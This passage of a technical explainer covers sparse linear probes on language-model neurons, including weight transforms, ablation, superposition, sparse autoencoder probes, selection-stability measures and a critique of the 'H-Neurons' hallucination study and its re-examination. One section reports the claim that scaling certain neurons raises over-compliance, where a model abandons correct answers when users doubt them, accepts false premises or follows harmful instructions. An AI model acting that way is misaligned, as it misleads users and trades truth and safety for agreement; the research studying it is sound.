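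Some of the smaller findings in Donnelly and Roegiest are less secure. They say the unit appears to hinder the probe on SST, where removing it raised accuracy by 0.11 points. The accuracies match the standard SST test set of 1,821 sentences, so the probe classified only two more sentences correctly. They also removed each unit in turn and found one whose removal raised accuracy to 92.15%, seven more correct sentences than the full probe. That was the best of 4,096 attempts on the same test set, so the gain could easily be chance. Removing several such units together did not improve accuracy substantially, as one would expect if the individual gains were mostly noise.

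Donnelly and Roegiest also trained probes on 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most did better on SST than the sentiment unit alone. This shows that much of the information lies in other units, but it compares 100 units with one. When they compared single units, they found that some rival the sentiment unit and many predict sentiment poorly, so the sentiment unit is unusually informative for a single unit. This doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run, because a network of the same kind that they trained from scratch also developed a strongly predictive unit, though with the opposite sign.

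### Neurons that help without carrying the signal

A neuron can have a large weight, and be necessary for good predictions, without carrying any information about the label. Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain imaging in 2014. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* illustrates it with two inputs:

x₁ = y − noise, x₂ = noise

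The sum of x₁ and x₂ is exactly y, so the best linear predictor gives each a weight of 1, even though x₂ is unrelated to y and only cancels the noise in x₁.

If x₁ and x₂ are neurons, the removal test can mislead too. When y and the noise are independent with equal variance, removing x₂ and refitting lowers the correlation between prediction and label from 1 to 0.71. Although x₂ alone cannot predict the label, a researcher might conclude from this drop that it holds part of the information about the label.

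Haufe and colleagues proposed a transformation of the weights. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives it as

a = Σₓw

where w holds the probe's weights and Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* also divides by the variance of the target, which for a single label changes only the scale. Each entry of a is the covariance between one input and the probe's output, so there is no need to compute the full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. In the example with y and noise of variance 1, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is −1. The two entries are

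a₁ = 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1
a₂ = (−1) × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0

The transformed value for the noise neuron is therefore zero.

The transformation also helps with the opposite error, overlooking an informative neuron because its weight is zero. In the earlier two-neuron example, L1 gave B a weight of zero, but the transformed values are 0.105 for A and 0.100 for B, which correctly shows that the two are almost equally informative. A researcher who wants to say which neurons carry a signal should therefore report these values alongside the weights. The values measure only correlations with the probe's output, so if the probe has learned a confound, they will identify neurons that carry the confound.

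### Changing activations while the model runs

Testing whether the model uses a neuron requires intervening in the model. The most common intervention is ablation, in which the researcher fixes the neuron's activation at some value, usually zero, runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with the normal one. For a language model, this comparison often uses the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next.

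Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes for more than 100 features, in ten categories, on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They followed up some of these probes with ablation. One feature was whether a text is in French. They found single neurons that were active almost only on French text, and fixed one of them at zero for every token. In the 70-million-parameter model, this raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%. Ablating a French neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2%. Loss on other kinds of text hardly changed.

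The damage was largely confined to French, which is good evidence that the models use these neurons to process French. But the effect was 40 times larger in the smaller model. That model has about 12,000 neurons and the larger one about 524,000, so the larger one may have many others that do similar work. Ablating a single neuron can't show whether the larger model has substitutes for it or makes little use of what it represents. Ablating several French neurons together and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects would help to distinguish these explanations.

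Zero may also be a poor choice of value. Setting a neuron to zero may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the property if the neuron is usually far from zero, and changes almost nothing if it is usually near zero. Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 dimensions to zero in layer 2 of BERT, and 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting its predictions. When they zeroed 600 to 700 dimensions, the model made many errors, but mostly by predicting meaningless punctuation.

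They had more success with shifting activations. To change a word's tense, for example, they moved its activations from the average for one tense towards and beyond the average for another, with larger steps for higher-ranked dimensions. They then counted how often the model's prediction kept the same basic word but changed the property, such as "made" in place of "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 dimensions produced this result in 37% of predictions, while zeroing 50 dimensions from the same ranking produced it in none. The shift also had side effects, as 49% of all predictions became wrong.

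Ranking dimensions by the difference between class averages usually gave lower probing accuracy than the two other methods. But in most of the intervention experiments, intervening on its top-ranked dimensions changed the property more often and required fewer dimensions. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the model uses these dimensions more than those chosen by the probes. The comparison probably favours this ranking, though, because the intervention shifts each dimension in proportion to the same difference between averages, so the ranking picks the dimensions that the intervention changes most. An intervention that moved every set of dimensions by the same total distance would be a fairer test.

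Radford and colleagues also intervened on the sentiment unit. When they fixed it at 1 or −1 while the network generated text, the network wrote reviews with the corresponding sentiment, although some negative reviews contained positive sentences. They show samples but don't report how often this worked. The samples are still direct evidence that the network's output depends on the unit. A probe can do well using only the sentiment unit, and the unit affects what the network writes, but a probe can also do well without it. Derogar Odolou and colleagues ran no interventions and say that their results don't establish that the selected neurons cause or prevent false answers.

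### When one neuron is too few

Sometimes a probe on three neurons does well even though a probe on one does badly. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features.

Gurnee and colleagues studied 21 compound expressions, such as "social security" and "prime factors", looking for neurons that respond when the two words occur together but not when either occurs with some other word. In their probing data, they found many single neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. On a much larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For example, three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", but each responded even more strongly to some other inputs. Those inputs differed from neuron to neuron,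 so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" from everything else almost perfectly.

The single-neuron probes had been accurate only because the probing data contained few of the other phrases. In another case, a neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but more than half of its activations were on section headings. Looking only at the strongest activations can also mislead. For one neuron that responded to "prime factors", 16 of the 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens of text were on a fragment of German words starting with "Schönhe".

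Composition can produce the same rise in accuracy between one neuron and three. A network might have separate neurons for footballers, basketball players and so on, but none for athletes in general, so a probe for athletes would need several of them. Or it might represent "living female soccer player" through three neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. A probe for that category would do poorly with any one of these neurons but well with all three, even if each neuron had a single clear meaning.

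Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are active together. If each athlete activates only the neuron for one sport, the feature is a union of narrower ones. If several neurons are active at once, the feature could be in superposition or could combine other features, as in the soccer example. Testing the neurons on a wide range of texts would help tell these apart, because neurons in superposition should also respond to unrelated things.

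The number of neurons a probe needs is also a poor measure of how well a network represents a feature. On average, probes needed fewer neurons in larger models, but for some features they needed more. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and people shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though that model makes finer distinctions.

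### The choice of axes

All these counts depend on the assumption that individual columns are meaningful. This is plausible for feed-forward neurons but not for residual stream dimensions, where Gurnee and colleagues see no reason to expect sparsity, apart from possible side effects of the training algorithm.

A rotation makes the problem concrete. If R is a rotation matrix, replacing each activation vector x by Rx and the probe's weights w by Rw leaves every prediction unchanged:

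(Rw)·(Rx) = w·x

The rotation also leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so a probe with an L2 penalty performs equally well before and after. But the number of non-zero weights can change from 1 to 4,096. One could even rotate the entire residual stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and obtain a network with practically the same outputs. Since the number of non-zero weights can change while the network's behaviour stays the same, we can learn little from it about how the network works.

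Suppose that one direction in the residual stream predicts the label with 85% accuracy, and that the other directions contain only noise, which is equally large in every direction. If the predictive direction lies along an axis, a one-dimension probe reaches 85%. If it points in a random direction, the best single axis gives about 52%, and the best ten axes about 57%. In both cases, the same information lies along a single direction. Any linear probe uses one direction, given by its weight vector w, and needs only one non-zero weight if w lies along an axis.

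A sparse probe that succeeds on residual dimensions therefore still shows that the information can be detected, and a surprisingly accurate one may mean that training has made some axes special. But failing to find a sparse probe doesn't show that the information is diffuse. The same caution applies to the studies by Antverg and Belinkov and by Durrani and colleagues, whose "neurons" include dimensions of this kind.

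### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe can also use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to express an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that these features correspond to concepts better than neurons or residual dimensions do. If so, a probe on a few of them might need fewer labelled examples. The features cannot add information, since the SAE computes them from the same activations.

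Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on their 113 yes-or-no tasks. They used published SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. To build an SAE probe, they took the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes of the training set, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those features. The competing methods, which used the ordinary activations, were logistic regression with an L2 penalty, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

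To avoid choosing probes by their test scores, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner choosing among several methods. For each task, they chose the ordinary method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process. The change in test AUROC measures how much access to SAE probes helps.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, validation data favoured an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. A fall is possible because a larger choice of methods also gives more chances to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. They then tried four harder conditions, in which they expected SAE features to be more useful:

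| Condition | What they varied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method on validation data, with and without SAE probes |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | The same |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Changed texts | Eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

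They compared two fixed methods for wrong labels and changed texts, because validation data would have been a bad guide to the test data. In the first three conditions, SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting. On the changed texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. Validation data favoured SAE probes in up to 40 tasks in some settings, so the lack of improvement can't be explained by the procedure never selecting them. The range of 2 to 1,024 examples covers most of the sizes where the expected advantage should have appeared, so this is strong evidence against that advantage for small datasets.

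One reason for the poor results is that an SAE feature can be narrower than it looks. On the task of detecting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", one feature reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on sentences translated into French. Tests on translations of the phrase showed that the feature didn't respond to the French one at all. Kantamneni and colleagues also removed features whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to a task. On two tasks this raised AUROC on the changed texts by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the drop caused by the change of texts, so irrelevant features explain only a small part of the problem.

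An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues (2024) found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each feature's highest activation over all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes in 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% when both used the last token. Ordinary probes can also use all the tokens. Bricken and colleagues did this by taking the maximum of each residual dimension, which works poorly, as one would expect if the dimensions have no individual meaning. With an ordinary probe that learns how to weight the tokens, the share of datasets where SAE probes won fell to 8.7%.

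SAE features did help expose problems in the datasets. On the task of distinguishing human text from ChatGPT text, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later found that a logistic regression probe could reveal the same flaw when they applied it to other texts and looked at which tokens it scored highest. Using SAEs was more convenient because the features already had descriptions.

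They don't treat their results as a judgment on SAEs in general, since even a dictionary of the model's true features might give probes only a small advantage. The tests for neurons also apply to a claim that a few SAE features hold the information about a label, except that the comparison with random sets needs to change. Most SAE features are inactive on most texts, so random sets of 16 would usually predict almost nothing and be too easy to beat. A better comparison is with the best 16 features left after removing the selected ones.

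## Does a sparse probe pick the same neurons on new data?

In the running example, a ten-neuron probe that reaches 85% accuracy might reach the same accuracy with a different set of ten neurons if it were trained on another 600 texts from the same source. Selection stability is how much the selected set stays the same when a researcher resamples the data. Anyone who says that a property lies in ten particular neurons is also predicting that a probe trained on a second sample would select roughly the same ten.

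### Counting shared neurons

The most familiar measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two sets of ten that share six contain 14 different neurons, so their similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. To pass a threshold of 0.7, they must share at least nine, because eight gives 8/12, or 0.67. With more than two sets, researchers average the similarity over all pairs.

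Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) compared 15 measures of stability in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* and found that none had all five properties they wanted. Jaccard similarity doesn't correct for the overlap expected by chance, which grows with the size of the sets. Two random sets of 10 neurons from 4,096 share an average of 0.02 neurons, but two random sets of 2,048 share an average of 1,024, which gives a similarity of 0.33.

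Their own measure starts from how often each neuron appears. If a researcher runs the selection M times on d neurons, and a share p_f of the runs select neuron f, the variance of that neuron's selection is

s_f² = [M/(M − 1)] × p_f(1 − p_f)

This is zero for a neuron that every run selects or no run selects. With k̄ as the average number of neurons per run, the stability is

Φ = 1 − Σ s_f² / [k̄(1 − k̄/d)]

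The denominator is the value that the sum would have on average if every run picked its neurons at random. Φ is therefore 1 when all the sets are identical and 0 on average when they are random. Take five runs that each select ten of the 4,096 neurons, with these results:

| Number of neurons | Runs that select each one | s_f² for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
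| 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The variances add up to 4.3, so Φ is 1 − 4.3/9.98, or 0.57. Only four neurons appear in every run, and the five runs select 21 different neurons in total.

When every run selects exactly k neurons and pairs of runs share r on average, the formula becomes (r − k²/d)/(k − k²/d). For ten neurons out of 4,096, k²/d is only 0.02, so Φ nearly equals the fraction of neurons shared, and sharing six of ten gives 0.60. Nogueira and colleagues use a scale from research on agreement between human raters, where values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. A Jaccard similarity of 0.7 means sharing about 82% of the neurons, so that threshold is stricter than the 0.75 cutoff for "excellent".

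### Resamples that share texts

Most researchers have only one dataset, so they measure stability on resamples of it. These resamples share texts, which usually makes the selection look more stable than it is.

Take the earlier neurons A and B, which predict the label equally well, so that an L1 probe keeps only the one with the higher correlation in its sample. Two new samples would lead to the same choice half the time. But if A happens to be ahead in the researcher's 600 texts, it has a head start in every resample of them. If the gap between A's and B's correlations is roughly normally distributed, and c is the correlation between the gaps in two samples, the two choices agree with probability

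1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

| How the two samples arise | Texts in one that are also in the other | c | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new samples | None | 0 | 50% |
| Two disjoint halves of the 600 | None | 0 | 50% |
| Two random halves of the 600 | 50% | 0.5 | 67% |
| Two bootstrap samples | 63% | 0.5 | 67% |
| Training parts of two 80/20 splits | 80% | 0.8 | 80% |

Disjoint halves avoid the problem, but each has only 300 texts. If A is slightly better than B, a probe trained on 300 texts is less likely to pick A than one trained on 600, so disjoint halves can make the selection look less stable than it would be on full-sized samples. Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, measured stability on subsets with 80% overlap, on disjoint halves and across separate datasets. Reporting the first two together shows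 how much of the apparent stability comes from shared texts.

All these measures count exact matches. If one run picks neuron A and another picks neuron B, they count this as a complete disagreement, even if both neurons carry the same signal. Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019) address this problem in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*. Exact matches are still the relevant measure for a localisation claim, though, because the claim is about neuron A specifically.

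### Stability selection

Resampling can also help to choose the neurons. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, propose the following procedure:

1. Draw a random half of the examples without replacement.
2. Run the usual selection method, such as L1, on that half.
3. Repeat about 100 times and record how often each input appears.
4. Keep the inputs that appear in at least a share π of the runs, with π between 0.6 and 0.9.

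They prove that, under two assumptions, the expected number of irrelevant inputs in the final set is at most

q² / [(2π − 1)p]

where p is the number of inputs and q is the average number that one run selects. A short argument for pairs of disjoint halves shows where this comes from. If a run selects an irrelevant neuron with probability at most q/p, both halves of a pair select it with probability at most (q/p)², because they contain different texts. A neuron that appears in a share π of all halves must appear in both halves of at least a share 2π − 1 of the pairs. By Markov's inequality, the chance of that is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1), and adding this up over at most p irrelevant neurons gives the bound.

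With 4,096 neurons, ten selected per run and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.03 false selections. With 57 selected per run, it is still just below one. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) introduces a version of the method that always draws its subsamples in such pairs.

The first assumption is that the original method does no worse than random guessing. The second is much harder to satisfy with neurons. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that in practice it means every irrelevant input has the same chance of selection. An irrelevant neuron that correlates with an informative one is more likely to be selected than most, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is stronger than they would like, though the bound held up well in their experiments on real data.

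One of those experiments is close in size to the running example, with 4,088 genes and 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They shuffled the measurements of all but six genes, so that only those six could be related to vitamin production. The L1 model chosen by cross-validation included 14 shuffled genes, and only three of the six real ones stood out as the penalty varied. At least four stood out when they used selection frequencies instead. When they also varied the penalty on each gene at random from run to run, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

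Stability selection can miss neurons that share a signal. If A and B are equally good and each run picks one of them, each appears in about half the runs and neither reaches 0.6. With 400 copies of one neuron, each would appear in about one run in 400. No neuron would stand out, so the result would be empty even though 400 neurons carry the signal. For related inputs, Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often a run selects at least one member of the group. For A and B, that would be nearly every run.

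Haury and colleagues compared 32 ways of selecting genes for breast cancer prognosis. Combining selections from 50 bootstrap samples generally brought no improvement, and a simple t-test on each gene gave the best results overall.

### Gene lists that changed with the patients

Cancer researchers ran into unstable selections twenty years ago. They measured the activity of thousands of genes in tumours, usually from at most a few hundred patients, and published short lists of genes that predicted how the disease would develop. Ein-Dor and colleagues point out that two breast cancer lists, of 456 and 231 genes, shared only 17 genes, a Jaccard similarity of 0.03.

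Differences in patients and measuring technology could have explained this. To rule out both, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues analysed a single dataset in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* and varied which patients they used to select the genes. The list still changed a great deal, and the same analysis could have produced many lists that predicted equally well.

*Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays* (Michiels, Koscielny and Hill, 2005) applied repeated random splits to seven published studies. The selected genes again depended heavily on which patients were in the training set. A German summary, *Funktionelle Genomik und Tumorprognose* (Bischoff, 2005), reports that classification was very unreliable in five of the studies, and that Michiels and colleagues considered the published results of all seven too optimistic.

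In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (2006), Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated that two breast cancer studies would each need several thousand patients to produce gene lists that share half their genes. That overlap is a Jaccard similarity of only 0.33.

Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, tested this on real data by combining eight datasets into one with 1,372 samples. With 600 samples, the size of the running example, independently selected lists shared 16.56% of their genes on average. With 300 samples, predictions from different lists agreed for up to 94.61% of patients. The predictions became consistent with far fewer samples than the lists did, although some of the agreement may be chance, since two classifiers that put most patients in the same class will often agree.

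Random genes also predicted nearly as well as selected ones. In Haury and colleagues' tests with one simple classifier, lists of 100 random genes had an average AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.63 for genes that L1 selected and 0.66 for genes that the t-test selected.

These figures don't transfer directly to probes. Gene activity predicts the course of breast cancer only weakly, while many probes separate their classes almost perfectly, and finding a strong signal in a few neurons takes fewer examples. But the breast cancer studies show that predictions can be accurate and repeatable even when the selected inputs are mostly different each time.

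### The H-Neurons claim

In *H-Neurons* (December 2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues made a localisation claim of this kind about language models. (They are a different group from the Gao and colleagues who wrote *RAPTOR*.) They reported that fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers, and called these neurons H-Neurons.

For each of six models, they sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times, with no "I don't know" responses. Another language model marked the words in each response that gave the answer. For every neuron, they divided the size of the vector it adds to the layer's output by the size of the whole output. They averaged this share over the answer tokens, and separately over the other tokens.

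They then fitted an L1 logistic regression to separate the answer tokens of wrong answers from everything else, and kept the neurons with positive weights. They chose the penalty that gave the highest sum of the probe's held-out accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons switched off. This favours sets of neurons that can be switched off without much harm to the model's performance, so good performance after switching them off is partly a result of the selection.

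The printed formula for the labels contradicts this description, because it gives label 1 to the answer tokens of correct answers instead of wrong ones. Since Gao and colleagues keep only positive weights, following the formula would select neurons that predict correct answers. The rest of the paper agrees with the description, so the formula is probably a misprint, but anyone who reimplements the method from it will get the wrong neurons.

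They tested the probes on single sampled answers to questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (general questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and a set about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. The baseline was a probe on the same number of random neurons. Each cell gives the accuracy with H-Neurons, then with random neurons.

| Model | Selected neurons per thousand | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
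|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
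| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The selected neurons (H-Neurons) beat the random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons, usually by 10 points or more, although the probes were trained only on trivia questions. This is good evidence that H-Neurons help detect hallucinations. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where the H-Neurons scored 43.1%, or 7.5 points below the random neurons. Gao and colleagues nevertheless write that H-Neurons do better across all models and settings.

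Outperforming random sets of neurons doesn't show that the selected neurons are the only set that could do so. Gao and colleagues didn't report whether the probe would select the same neurons from a second sample of questions.

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often a model accepted a false premise, adopted false information from the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or followed a harmful instruction. These rates generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 for each unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady; in Gemma-3-4B, for example, the rate of abandoning correct answers first rose and then fell. They conclude that the neurons drive "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. They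 don't report the effect of scaling random neurons by the same factors, so it is unclear how much of the change is specific to H-Neurons.

### The re-examination

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues tested the claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), using Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They selected neurons separately for TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, starting from 2,000 samples of each, and proposed five diagnostics. The table shows the Gemma 3 4B results for the first three diagnostics and the fifth.

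| Diagnostic | Sign of a problem | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Mean Jaccard similarity over five bootstrap samples | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top of an L2 probe | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Neurons shared with the TriviaQA set | Hardly any | – | 4 | 1 |

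The remaining diagnostic compares interventions on the selected neurons with interventions on random ones. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons detect hallucinations and influence the model, but are not the only place the signal is found.

Cavus and colleagues selected between 4 and 10 neurons, far fewer than the roughly 35 of Gemma's 348,160 implied by Gao and colleagues' share of 0.10 per thousand. They used a fixed penalty instead of searching for one, and they counted negative weights as well as positive ones, which should have made their sets larger. Gao and colleagues excluded refusals, but Cavus and colleagues treated them as wrong answers, so their probes may partly detect refusals. Their diagnostics therefore describe a similar procedure, not the original list of neurons.

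#### Correlated neighbours

Of the 22 neurons, 19 have a strong correlate, so there were alternatives to the neurons L1 selected. But a correlation of 0.7 is too weak to show that the alternatives predict the label as well. If neuron A has a correlation of 0.5 with the label and 0.7 with neuron B, B's correlation with the label can be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. The diagnostic also needs a baseline, because with nearly 350,000 neurons to compare against, most neurons might have a correlate this strong, whether or not an L1 probe would select them.

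The low overlap between the L1 and L2 lists is also only indirect evidence, because each neuron in a large correlated group may rank low in an L2 probe even if the group as a whole is very informative.

#### Five resamples and a strict threshold

The Jaccard values of 0.45, 0.47 and 0.69, which correspond to sharing about 62%, 64% and 82% of the neurons, all fall below the threshold of 0.7. On the scale Nogueira and colleagues use, the first two would count as intermediate to good and the third as excellent. The threshold is especially strict for small sets, since two sets of four neurons that share three have a Jaccard value of only 0.6. Cavus and colleagues call their thresholds empirical guidelines and say the field should develop better ones.

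However, bootstrap samples share many of their texts, so the true stability is probably lower than these values suggest. Five resamples also give only a rough average, because the ten pairs they form reuse the same five sets and are not independent. The safest reading is that, for two of the three datasets, more than a third of the selected neurons changed from one resample to the next.

The overlap between datasets, however, suggests that the selected neurons stand out in some way. The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets come from entirely different questions, yet they share four neurons, where chance would give 0.0002. One of the four, neuron 4146 in layer 16, also appears in MedGemma's BioASQ set. If hundreds of neurons carried interchangeable copies of the signal, probes trained on separate samples would rarely pick the same ones. The shared neurons may simply have larger or more variable activations,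 which L1 favours unless the researcher rescales them. The formal test adds little, because even the single neuron shared by TriviaQA and NQ-Open gives p = 0.0001.

#### Comparing the detection scores

Cavus and colleagues say their detection results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, with gaps of 0.311 and 0.474 against 0.149 and 0.150. However, the gaps measure different things, since theirs is AUROC minus 0.5 and the original's is the accuracy with H-Neurons minus the accuracy with random neurons. They also attribute the original figures to a different model family, but the figures match the Gemma-3-4B row of the original table exactly (for example, 76.9 − 62.0 = 14.9 for TriviaQA).

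A fairer comparison uses only probes trained on TriviaQA, and compares the original accuracy on balanced test sets with balanced accuracy in the re-examination:

| Test questions | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |

The re-examination therefore confirms that a few neurons can detect wrong answers, but not that its smaller sets do so better.

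Its scores also vary from run to run. The NQ-Open probe had an AUROC of 0.628 in one run and 0.702 in another, a difference of 0.074. Cavus and colleagues report that Gemma consistently outperforms MedGemma, but its lead is only 0.016 on NQ-Open and 0.019 on BioASQ. Only its 0.076 lead on TriviaQA exceeds the difference between the two NQ-Open runs.

The probes transferred to other datasets in all six directions, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. The BioASQ and NQ-Open probes share no neurons, yet the BioASQ probe reached 0.646 on NQ-Open questions and the NQ-Open probe reached 0.809 on BioASQ questions. Different neurons can therefore carry much the same signal, which is the clearest evidence in either paper against a unique set of neurons. The probes transferred better for ranking answers than for classifying them. Both BioASQ probes tested on other datasets had a balanced accuracy of about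 50%, so they would need a new threshold for each dataset.

#### Small causal effects

For the interventions, Cavus and colleagues used 500 held-out samples and five seeds, and measured how often the model answered correctly.

| Intervention | Gemma, TriviaQA | MedGemma, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
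| Random neurons in the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

The difference between the first two rows was significant for both models under McNemar's test. That test doesn't compare the selected neurons with the random ones, so it can't support the claim that the effect exceeds the random baseline. In Gemma, the random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half the effect of the selected ones. In MedGemma, they changed it by 1.8 points, twice as much as the selected neurons, though in the opposite direction.

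If these neurons promote false answers, setting them to zero should raise accuracy, but it lowered accuracy in both models. Doubling them also lowered accuracy, which suggests that any disturbance may do some harm. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out general damage to the model. They also measured correct answers instead of compliance, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the original finding about over-compliance.

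Both models are from the same family, and the stability tests cover only one model. The re-examination gives good reasons to doubt that the H-Neurons are unique, but the direct tests are still missing: a second search that excludes the selected neurons, and a comparison of the neurons selected on disjoint sets of questions.

### Reporting a set of neurons

A report on selected neurons needs to include everything a report on probe accuracy does, plus enough detail for another researcher to repeat the selection and compare the lists of neurons. The figures below are illustrative and continue the running example.

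| Item | Report for the running example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 4,096 neurons in layer 20, last token, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 on the training texts |
| Selection | L1 penalty lowered until ten neurons have weights, then a refit on those ten with an L2 penalty |
| Selected set | Layer and index of each neuron, with its weight and its covariance with the probe's output |
| Accuracy with ten neurons | 83.5% over ten splits, with the selection rerun in each; corrected 95% interval 78.0% to 89.0% |
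| Accuracy with all 4,096 | 85.0% |
| 250 random sets of ten | Mean 62% |
| Best ten of the other 4,086 | 81.5% |
| All of the other 4,086, refitted | 84.8% |
| Stability on 50 pairs of disjoint halves | 4.1 of 10 neurons shared on average; Φ = 0.41 |
| Selection frequency over the same 100 halves | Two neurons in at least 90 halves, five more in at least 50 |
| Intervention | None, so no claim that the model uses these neurons |

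The researcher could say that ten neurons predict the label almost as well as the whole layer. They could not say that only those ten contain the information, because the next ten reach 81.5%, and the 84.8% shows that a probe can work without the first ten. Only the two neurons selected in at least 90 halves are likely to be selected again in a new sample, so the researcher could report those two as repeatable and describe the other eight as one of many possible choices.
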